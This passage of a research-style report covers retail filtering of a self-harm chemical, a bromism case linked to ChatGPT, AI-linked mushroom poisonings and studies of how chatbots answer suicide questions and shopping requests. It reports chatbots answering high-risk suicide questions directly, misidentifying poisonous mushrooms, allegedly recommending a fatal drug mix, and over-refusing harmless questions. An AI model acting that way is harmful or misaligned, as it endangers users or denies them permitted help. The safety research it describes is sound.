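| Concentration | 10% or more by weight | The labeled percentage | Missing, inaccurate or differently measured figures |
| Buyer | A product customarily sold to consumers | The intended market, and ideally a verified account type | Home businesses and personal orders on business accounts |
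| Use | Exemptions for industry, food, drugs, devices and cosmetics | The product's regulatory category | Categories based only on the seller's claims |

The substance's name is easily confused with that of a different chemical. The House committee's report and the Congressional Record both use the wrong name in the bill's title, and a senator makes a similar slip in Duckworth's press release. A filter that copied the error would block the wrong product and allow the restricted one. Chemists avoid the problem with registry numbers, which identify a compound whatever a seller calls it. The bill does not include one, but a retailer can add it. Matching on the name alone would also catch harmless items, such as a book on curing meat.

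The bill covers products with a concentration of 10% or more. Duckworth's press release describes the threshold as "greater than 10%", and Trahan and others in the House debate also spoke of concentrations above 10%. The difference matters little to most readers, but a programmer has to choose between > and ≥, and the text of the bill makes ≥ correct. A more common difficulty is a listing that gives no percentage. Treating a blank as zero would exempt the sellers who disclose least, so it would be safer to hold the listing until the seller supplies the figure and a label or laboratory certificate to support it.

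Whether a chemical is a "consumer product" depends on how it customarily reaches the market, not on who places a particular order. A store that wants to keep the concentrated form away from consumers must therefore check each account itself, and confirming that a business exists does little to establish why one of its employees is ordering.

The use test is the least suited to automation, because the same powder may be an industrial chemical or a food additive depending on how the seller presents it. If software accepts the word "food" on a label as proof of an exemption, any seller can bypass the filter by adding that word. A retailer can avoid this by refusing every consumer sale at or above the threshold, whatever the label says, and having a trained employee review exemption claims. This policy is stricter than the bill, but it would inconvenience ordinary customers very little, since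 home curers can use the weaker mixes. It would be much harder to justify for bleach or paracetamol, which people need in the form that can poison them.

The bill's precise definition also means that it would not cover the next chemical people start using for self-harm. Congress has been considering the bill since June 2023. In the UK, ministers can add a substance to the Poisons Act lists by regulation, without a new act of Parliament, and a company can change its own list even faster.

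## The man who replaced table salt after consulting ChatGPT

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He ate it for three months and developed bromism, or bromide poisoning. *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published the report in August 2025.

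### Diagnosis and recovery

The man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements.

The first clue was the man's anion gap, which doctors calculate by subtracting the chloride and bicarbonate in the blood from the sodium. The result is normally positive, but his was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. The chloride reading was too high because the hospital's standard test counts large amounts of bromide as chloride. The doctors consulted a poison center and ruled out other causes, which left bromide as the most likely explanation. A dedicated test eventually found bromide in his blood at more than 200 times the normal upper limit.

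Within a day of his admission, the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. They gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic. Over three weeks, his blood chemistry returned to normal and his mind cleared. He stopped taking the antipsychotic before he left the hospital and was still stable two weeks later.

As he improved, he explained what he had been eating. He had read that table salt was unhealthy but had found only advice about reducing sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to run a personal experiment and cut chloride from his diet.

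The diagnosis of bromism is secure. The man's very restrictive diet had also left him short of several vitamins, which may have added to his symptoms, but it cannot explain his bromide level. Bromism was once familiar to doctors and may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. US regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. This history matters for judging the assistant's answer because few people today would recognize bromide as a poison without a warning. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that the hallucinations are more relevant to psychiatrists than the part played by AI.

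### What the doctors knew about the conversation

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They had only his account, given while he was recovering from psychosis, of reading that bromide could replace chloride. They thought the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning, and inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Nobody can now establish whether he mentioned food or whether the answer included a warning that he overlooked.

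The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. The response included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. It also didn't include a question about why they wanted to know, which they would expect a medical professional to ask.

The test makes the man's account plausible, but it does not reproduce his conversation. The question, as reported, did not mention diet, and ChatGPT's answers vary with the wording of a question and with what the user has already written. The test is also weak evidence of how the assistants of late 2026 would respond, since they are several generations newer.

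Some retellings make claims that the case report does not support. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that ChatGPT suggested the swap, and that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, an article for the hospital system UVA Health, writes that the man "was told" the replacement was a good choice. The remedy depends on what ChatGPT actually said. An assistant that recommends bromide as a food needs better medical knowledge, while one that lists it in reply to a chemistry question may be accurate but fail to consider how the person will use the answer.

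According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI referred reporters to its terms when the case was published, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and users should not rely on the output as their only source. The terms are weak protection for someone reading an answer about salt, who is unlikely to have them in mind and may not think of the question as medical.

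### How a correct answer could lead to a poisoning

The plan started with the man's own mistake. Health advice to eat less salt is mainly about sodium, which sodium bromide also contains. He was cutting out chloride, which his body needed, and keeping the sodium that doctors warn about. An assistant that knew his goal could have pointed this out before discussing any substitute.

The word "replace" then caused trouble because its meaning depends on the setting. Bromide and chloride are similar in size and electrical charge, so one can sometimes replace the other in a cleaning product. In the body, this similarity lets bromide pass through nerve cell channels that normally carry chloride and disrupt brain activity.

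An 1871 note, *Bromide of Sodium*, reported a New York doctor's view that sodium bromide could replace table salt in food as a treatment for epilepsy. In 1890, *Sodium versus Potassium Salts* reported a Dr. Laborde's protest against the assumption that chemically related salts are interchangeable. A statement that bromide can replace chloride may therefore be accurate in one setting but dangerous in another.

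If the man received an answer like the one in the doctors' test, he learned that context matters but not which context applied. Someone who has been reading about diets will probably assume the context is food.

He then bought the product easily. The case report does not identify the seller or describe the label, so the package may have carried a warning that he ignored. Nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT found the seller or placed the order. It is only known to have named the substance, which is the first of the five steps from advice to delivery.

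A clarifying question or a plain warning could have interrupted this sequence while barely inconveniencing people who want the chemical for an ordinary use, such as treating a hot tub.

| Reply | Effect on someone treating a hot tub | Effect on someone replacing table salt |
|---|---|---|
| "Context matters" | None | May not realize that the caution applies to food |
| "Is this for cleaning or for food?" | One extra message | Reveals the plan, if the person answers accurately |
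| "Not for eating" | One extra sentence | Learns of the danger without having to explain the plan |

The question would have given the assistant a chance to correct the man's misunderstanding about sodium, but asking helps only if the user answers and the assistant handles the reply well. The warning reaches even someone who reads one answer and leaves. The warning alone, though, might lead him to look for another substitute for chloride.

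Two sentences can largely serve both purposes: "Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, but it is poisonous to eat. If you want to cut down on salt, sodium is the part to reduce." Nobody can know whether the man would have listened. He was confident enough to experiment on himself for three months, but he was doing it for his health, which gave him good reason to take the warning seriously.

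A filter for suicidal intent would have missed him, as it misses any buyer who does not know the danger. Even if a crisis banner had appeared by mistake, he would not have learned from it that the product was poisonous.

A product-specific warning would have reached him if sodium bromide had been on the list. A list based on suicide cases or sudden rises in poison-center reports would probably omit it, because bromism is now rare. A list of products that trigger a warning can be much longer than a list of products an assistant refuses to sell, because an unnecessary warning takes the customer only a moment to read. It could include any chemical not sold as food, with the warning shown whenever the question might be about eating.

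### Other poisonings after AI advice

Most of the other cases reported in 2025 and 2026 involve wild mushrooms. A man in Wakayama, Japan, thought he had found an edible kind and took his mushrooms to a botanical garden to check, but the staff were unavailable. He sent a photograph to an AI instead, which also identified them as edible, according to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025). They were poisonous, and he went to the hospital but recovered fully.

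A family of three in Wuhan, China, also used AI to check their own judgment. The parents said they had picked mushrooms for years and wanted to be safe. People's Daily Health's *Family of three poisoned after AI identifies mushrooms* (2026) reports that the AI did not identify any of the mushrooms as poisonous, all three fell ill, and the child needed intensive care. In both cases, the AI's answer seemed to confirm what the person already believed, which may have made it more persuasive than an unexpected answer.

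Warnings don't always work either. In June 2026 a vice president of Douyin Group, the company behind the Chinese assistant Doubao, responded to reports that a user had eaten poisonous mushrooms after Doubao misidentified them. According to the company's account in Science and Technology Daily's *“Certified as non-toxic by AI”* (2026), Doubao named an edible species but warned that it was easily confused with a highly toxic one, and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that the user suffered acute kidney failure.

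If that account is complete, the user may have given more weight to the name of an edible species than to the warning that followed it. An assistant could reduce this risk by putting the warning first, or by declining to name a species from a photograph when the user might eat the mushroom.

Science and Technology Daily also describes a man in Zhuji who needed intensive care after an AI had called his mushrooms non-toxic. When reporters questioned several leading assistants in August 2026, all replied that they could not reliably identify poisonous mushrooms. That is encouraging, but an assistant that gives this answer when asked about its limits may still confidently name a mushroom when a user sends a picture.

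In a lawsuit filed in California in May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that, in the complaint, they say the chatbot "actively recommended" the mixture on the day of the overdose. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the model is no longer available, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*. These allegations go further than anything in the bromide case, where the assistant may only have answered a chemistry question.

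French poison centers recorded 1,923 mushroom poisonings in the second half of 2022 and linked 30 of them (1.6%) to smartphone recognition apps, The Connexion (2023) reported. Those apps were not chatbots, but the figure shows that poison centers can measure the role of software if they ask about it.

The centers received reports of nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September 2026 alone, and again found that apps had contributed to some cases, according to Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026). Yang (2026) writes in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French specialists suspect AI identification explains a recent jump. This remains a suspicion, since a good mushroom season would also increase poisonings.

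These cases don't show how often AI advice leads to a poisoning. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*. Counting each person once a week, that is about 12 billion uses a year. If one in 100 million of those uses led to a poisoning, there would be about 120 cases a year, and doctors would publish very few of them. AI assistants may also prevent poisonings, but prevented poisonings rarely become case reports.

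The bromide report shows that a person can consult a chatbot, order a chemical online and end up in hospital without intending any harm. It cannot show that the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since he was already looking for a way to avoid chloride and might have found bromide through a search engine. One such case is enough to justify adding "not for eating" to an answer, but it is a poor reason to refuse to discuss bromide, because refusing would deprive many people of useful information.

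### What poison centers advise

In *AI Medical Diagnosis*, an undated page apparently from ChatGPT's early period, America's Poison Centers tells the public not to rely on chatbots in a poisoning because the information may be wrong or outdated and could delay treatment. It recommends calling a poison center or using its own online tool, which applies rules written by experts to details about the person and the product.

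The centers mainly argue that the right advice depends on facts a caller may not think to mention. Drummond gives the example of an iron supplement that is safe for her but could poison her three-year-old. She writes that AI models do not reliably check whether the patient is an adult or a child. Bruce Ruck, managing director of the New Jersey center that took the call from the pregnant woman referred by an AI platform, told Rutgers Health that the most important information often emerges only in conversation.

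Chatbots can answer clear questions about poisoning well. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (2025), a review, cites studies in which ChatGPT's answers about poisoning were often indistinguishable from those of experts. But those studies do not address situations like the bromide case, where the question may not have seemed to be about poisoning. The man also had no reason to call a poison center, because he thought he was improving his diet. For someone like him, the warning has to come before the purchase, from the assistant or the store.

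Sending every worried user to a poison center strains the centers. Those in France have struggled with a surge in calls since July 23, 2026, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results there. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. In Paris, at least half of callers say they have consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar service. Some apologize for calling about something that seems minor, but say the AI frightened them and gave them the number. One asked about yogurt a day past its date, and another about a salad that had contained a slug.

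The timing and the callers' explanations make AI a likely cause of the extra calls. These calls could delay urgent ones, because in Marseille emergency doctors who need an antidote for a patient in a coma use the same line as the public. The centers have asked the government for €2 million a year and are considering using a recorded message to ask people without symptoms to call back during office hours. A doctor working on the problem has written to Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for better answers from their chatbots, but none of the companies had replied by late November.

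An assistant could help by answering the yogurt question itself and making referrals only when needed, such as when someone has swallowed a hazardous product, has symptoms or cannot identify what a child has eaten. To tell whether a referral is needed, it would often have to ask the kind of clarifying question that was missing from the doctors' test.

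## How chatbots answer questions about suicide and poisons

The doctors in the bromide case asked an old model a single question. Researchers have run much larger tests with questions about suicide, including some about poisons. These tests show how readily an assistant names a substance, which is the first step toward buying one.

### The same thirty questions in 2025 and 2026

The best-known test is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), from the research organization RAND. McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated how likely an answer to each was to enable self-harm, according to Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* The ratings sorted the questions into five levels of risk, from very low, such as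 which state has the highest suicide rate, to very high, such as a request for instructions.

Researchers asked ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of questions about suicide, putting each question 100 times and collecting 9,000 answers in all. A review of 11 studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), reports that the chatbots did well at the extremes of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three declined the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made no statistically clear difference to whether a chatbot answered.

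ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, as 404 Media reported, compared with 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers about the lethality of poisons. But only five of the 30 questions were high risk, so always answering just one of them adds 20 percentage points to a chatbot's score, as happened with ChatGPT and one of the poison questions.

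Chatbots sometimes refuse questions about suicide that they should answer directly, a problem known as over-refusal. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the US each year, and ChatGPT declined to name online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts.

The companies have since replaced all three models. *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which McBain co-wrote, reports how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama answered the 30 questions in February and March 2026. The researchers asked each question 100 times in the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which other developers use to build products on a model.

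Answers were direct more often through the API than in the apps. For high-risk questions, 80.1% of API answers were direct, compared with 48.4% of app answers. For very-high-risk questions, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%. The apps may include safety controls that the API lacks, so people who use the same model through another company's product may get less protection unless that company adds its own controls.

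Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, also repeated the 30 questions, using only APIs. They compared six general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. This table gives the share of direct answers from the general-purpose models:

| Model | Very-low-risk questions | High-risk questions | Very-high-risk questions |
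|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 63.0% | 2.4% | 0% |

An ideal model would score high in the very-low-risk column and near zero in the very-high-risk column. None of these models did both. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 never answered a high-risk question directly, but they also held back on many harmless ones. Ash was the most cautious, directly answering only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be good judgment or indiscriminate avoidance.

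Newer versions sometimes answered high-risk questions more often than older ones. GPT-5.1 did so more than twice as often as GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 fell between them. Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers to very-high-risk questions came from one question, which it answered in 81 of 100 runs.

The results of the two repeats do not form a trend, because the teams tested different sets of models and used different AI judges to decide which answers were direct. Results also depend on the choice of test, so a company could give very different impressions of its model by accurately citing one test or another. On another published set of unsafe requests, every model that Stamatis and colleagues tested responded appropriately nearly every time. On a third set, GPT-5 gave potentially harmful answers to 12% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and GPT-5.1 to 44%.

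### An audit of real conversations

People in distress rarely word their messages the way test questions do. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and colors for levels of danger. When the user later wrote in this code, the filter that scans messages for risk missed it, but the chatbot recognized it and offered crisis resources.

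A study of how the chatbot Ash handles language about suicide and self-harm used a random sample of 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's filter had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

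The other three conversations involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user promised to contact another person, and in another, the user later wrote that the urge had passed. An audit that checks only for a hotline number counts both conversations as failures, although they may have helped.

The reported 0.38% failure rate is those three cases as a share of all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the filter missed, nearly 4% received no crisis resources.

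Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails to offer resources to a user at risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so a rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of the conversations that did, and the sample is too small to rule that out.

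Elbarbary and colleagues describe an evaluation of 29 commercial mental health chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. These results may not apply to other products. People open a mental health app to talk about how they feel, while someone who asks a general assistant about a chemical may show far fewer signs of a crisis.

### After the first answer

Some problems appear only in longer conversations. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, one per message. The clinicians rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

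The model almost always expressed empathy, but it invited the person to keep talking in only 14% of replies. Invitations became rarer as the person disclosed more, and by the seventh message the model was only 16% as likely to offer one as at the start. Judd and colleagues warn that a person could experience this as rejection. They tested only one model, roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, so their results are weak evidence about current assistants.

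Most newer chatbots keep talking with users who disclose suicidal thoughts and decline outside help, but many quickly stop recommending that help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

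Every chatbot recommended outside help, and 99.7% of conversations included the recommendation in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of replies after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in all such replies, but it also tended to present itself as the user's support instead of leading the user toward other people. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they note that nobody has tested which kind of persistence leads people to seek help.

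A more promising response would be to ask why the person does not want help, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help did so. The answer could change what an assistant recommends. For example, Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Such a person might still agree to call a friend.

### Purchase requests

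Of these tests, the closest to a purchase request is the one by Nepal and colleagues in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then changed the subject to medieval history. After the change, 54% of conversations included another recommendation to seek help. The share was 40% when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead and 68% when the user had stated an intention to act. Many chatbots therefore still took the disclosure into account, but the simulated user never asked about a product.

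A user might tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts, spend ten messages on other things and then ask where to buy a concentrated household chemical. The purchase request looks harmless on its own, so an assistant that ignores the earlier messages would treat the user as an ordinary customer. A test of single questions would not reveal this mistake.

McBain suggested to the Harvard Gazette that a series of questions about suicide should trigger a different response from the one each question would trigger alone. He also warned against penalizing people for sharing how they feel. An assistant could do both by continuing to talk with someone who discloses suicidal feelings while becoming more careful about discussing products and sellers.

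According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI found that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on. If the user returns in a new session, the assistant may not remember what they disclosed earlier. Memory across sessions could prevent this, but with some loss of privacy.

Researchers could test how chatbots respond to purchase requests by adapting VERA-MH, an open-source safety test in which an AI plays the user for up to 20 turns. The simulated users vary in their level of suicide risk and in how openly they talk about it, and some are at no risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a trial of VERA-MH in which six clinicians rated 90 of the conversations.

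A test of AI shopping help could have two simulated users request the same product, with only one first disclosing suicidal thoughts. The assistant would be wrong to link to a seller after the disclosure or to refuse the request without it. Varying the number of messages between the disclosure and the request would show how long the assistant takes the disclosure into account.

Such a test would still leave out people who do not intend to harm themselves. A user asking about drugs may express no suicidal thoughts, so the test would miss the kind of drug advice alleged in the Sam Nelson lawsuit, in which OpenAI denies wrongdoing. For these users, a test would have to check whether the assistant gives a clear warning.

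### What developers' rules cover

Saltz and Leibowicz compare the public policies of six developers as of February 2026. The companies agree most clearly on crisis resources, which most of them provide in some form. They differ more in what else they give users.

If a prompt very likely concerns suicide or self-harm, Google's policy is for Gemini to direct the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's approach includes having ChatGPT acknowledge the person's feelings, direct them to professional care and offer exercises that focus attention on their surroundings. Anthropic shows a crisis banner and tries to stop Claude from agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts.

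xAI forbids Grok from promoting or facilitating harm to a user's life. Meta gives developers who build on Llama a filter for answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, but the developers decide whether to use it. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention self-harm.

Broad rules like these don't settle difficult cases. Instructions clearly facilitate self-harm, but whether a product recommendation does depends on what the user has said. None of the summaries covers sellers, purchases or helping a user put a hazardous product out of reach.

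To Saltz and Leibowicz's knowledge, none of the companies contacts the police about a user at risk of suicide or connects the user directly to a person, so users have to seek further help themselves. OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. This policy protects people who would otherwise stay silent, but it also means the assistant's reply may be the only response to a disclosure.

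The law has also concentrated on crisis resources. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines the referral. All 17 chatbots in their audit gave the initial referral, so checking only for a referral could not have distinguished between them.

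### Putting distance between a person and a hazard

When clinicians include means restriction in a safety plan, they need the patient's agreement, because most of the steps happen at home after the appointment.

Someone at risk of suicide who has a hazardous product could ask a relative to keep it somewhere else for now. If the product has not arrived, they could cancel the order or ask someone else to take in the parcel. An assistant can suggest this without naming any method by asking whether the user has anything nearby they might use to hurt themselves and who could take it away.

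Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Some developers may worry that a chatbot would plant the idea by asking, but this research is a good reason not to avoid the question automatically, even though it studied conversations between people.

Nepal and colleagues measured how often chatbots gave this kind of advice. The table shows a selection of their results, as a share of each chatbot's replies after the user had declined outside help:

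| Chatbot | Advised means restriction | Asked about safety | Urged outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| ChatGPT default model | 66% | 98% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65% | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50% | 95% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29% | 100% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 14% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 5% | almost 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 84% | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 11% | 97% |

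Assistants can give this advice without being told that the user has anything dangerous. Some give it in almost every reply, though only one of the study's 15 opening messages mentioned having the means. ChatGPT's default model, which serves free users, gave the advice in two thirds of its replies.

The differences between versions suggest that not all developers treat means restriction as a fixed requirement. The rate fell from 95% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 65% in GPT-6 Sol, but rose from 14% in Claude Opus 5 to 29% in Claude Opus 5.5. Nepal and colleagues cannot explain why behavior changed between versions.

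These percentages may understate what some chatbots do because they leave out each chatbot's first reply, and a chatbot that advised locking something away in that reply might not repeat the advice. The researchers used APIs with no added instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The users were simulated, so the results do not show whether a real person would hand the product to someone else.

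### When a refusal does harm

A chatbot can refuse to give details about a method and still talk to the person who asked. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when chatbots refuse to talk to the person. The researchers gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models answered with and without a label describing the post's content, and with and without a response protocol that clinicians helped write.

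Without either kind of help, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 19%, and most of the other models refused very few. Refusal was mainly a problem with particular models, several of them small or old.

Poor answers were much more common. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from an online support community had at least one fault on a 29-item checklist. The main fault was failing to take account of what the person had disclosed. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them more likely to engage but did not reliably improve their replies.

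The protocol reduced both refusals and faults. It has separate instructions for three levels of concern, from addressing immediate safety and offering crisis resources at the highest to showing ordinary empathy without needless alarm at the lowest. An AI judge scored the replies, so the improvement may not translate into better outcomes for people. Still, the result suggests that an assistant needs specific guidance on how to respond to a risk, as well as the ability to detect it.

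Another objection to blunt refusals is that they may send people to a worse source. The tests show that other sources are available, since assistants answer the same high-risk question differently, and Cantor and colleagues got more direct answers when they bypassed the consumer apps. But none of these studies followed people after a refusal, so they cannot show how many look elsewhere, what they find or whether some give up.

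The possibility that people will look elsewhere is a weak argument for supplying the dangerous details. An assistant that names a substance or links to a seller provides the information immediately, whereas after a refusal some people will find it later and others may not find it at all.

The possibility that users will go elsewhere is a much better argument against ending the conversation. Another website may provide the seller's name without any check on whether the person is safe, and a crisis number alone may not be enough. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it, and that those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

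An assistant can withhold a product link and still ask whether the user is safe, suggest someone to call and help cancel an order. If it refuses and ends the conversation, it loses the chance to help a user who may then search elsewhere.

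## Filtering hazardous products in AI shopping assistants

A shopping assistant can withhold a dangerous product without ending the conversation, but only if it can identify the product as dangerous. It draws on millions of listings written by merchants, so its operator needs rules on what to exclude and software to apply them.

### What the assistants can do

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can all search for products, compare them and direct a buyer to a seller. By November 2026 each could also take payment from at least some US customers.

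ChatGPT has the narrowest payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet. It is open only to Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with eligible US cards, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, product categories or time periods. Category limits could also serve as means restriction. For example, a person with a safety plan could, while feeling well, bar their agent from buying chemicals or medicines.

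Gemini gained a shared shopping cart in October. The cart holds products from several retailers and takes payment through Google Pay, while each retailer remains the legal seller (Constantin, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, 2026). Customers complete some orders in the cart and others on the retailer's own site (Southern, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, 2026). Google also offers an agent that buys from a merchant's website at the customer's request.

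Alexa for Shopping replaced Amazon's earlier assistant, Rufus, in May, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). It can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. It can also complete purchases of some products from other stores, using the customer's saved address and card.

A fourth assistant, Meta's Muse, works across many shops, though Amazon blocked it in September. Meta describes shopping as Muse's most common use, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). More than 400 million customers used Amazon's own assistant in a year, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside agents. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the filters inside retailers' own assistants currently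 matter most.

### What the rules prohibit and who enforces them

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, exclude "dangerous chemicals and hazardous materials" from ChatGPT's shopping features, including highly toxic, poisonous and corrosive substances. They also exclude prescription-only medicines, health supplements and recalled products. They do not name individual dangerous chemicals or set concentration limits for them.

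A broad category can cover a new hazard without an update, but somebody has to decide which products it includes. Many drain cleaners are corrosive, so a literal reading would remove them along with industrial acids. A merchant cannot tell from the policy whether OpenAI reads it that way.

Google's *Dangerous products* policy for merchants prohibits products that contain the curing salt at concentrations above 10%, almost the same threshold as in the federal bill. It also prohibits products that have a proven, unresolved risk of death or serious injury and have been the subject of a recall or consumer advisory. Google may reject other hazardous materials under its *Local legal requirements and safety standards*.

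Google is stricter about what people can buy inside Gemini. Its technical guide *Prepare your Merchant Center account* excludes pharmaceuticals from this checkout, along with anything that requires an ID check. Paracetamol would therefore be ineligible, as would any product for which a state requires an ID check.

The merchant must also turn on Google's checkout for each product, and a product is left out if the setting is blank. When Google instead passes a cart to a merchant that supports the feature, every approved product is included unless the merchant excludes it, according to *Prepare your Merchant Center account*. A hazardous product that nobody has reviewed is therefore less likely to reach Google's checkout than the merchant's.

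Amazon runs both the store and the assistant, so it controls most of what Alexa for Shopping can recommend. Neither Amazon's launch announcement nor its help page for the assistant lists products that Alexa will not recommend. Alexa also makes purchases from other stores, so any restrictions on Amazon's own catalog would need to cover those purchases too.

Merchants are mainly responsible for following the rules. OpenAI's merchant guide, *Get Started*, requires them to keep prohibited products out of their catalogs, and OpenAI can remove a listing or restrict the merchant. Google likewise makes retailers responsible for obeying the law. It can stop a product from appearing, and the merchant can appeal. Google usually warns a merchant at least seven days before suspending its account.

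This arrangement works for careful merchants but is a weak check on those that do not know or care what they are selling. The company behind the assistant can compare listings from many merchants, so it is better placed to notice a missing ingredient or an implausible label.

Payment services are unlikely to fill the gap in filtering hazardous products. OpenAI separately lists the types of business that payment networks commonly restrict, such as debt relief and cryptocurrency. That list seems designed to prevent financial losses and fraud, and it does not include chemicals.

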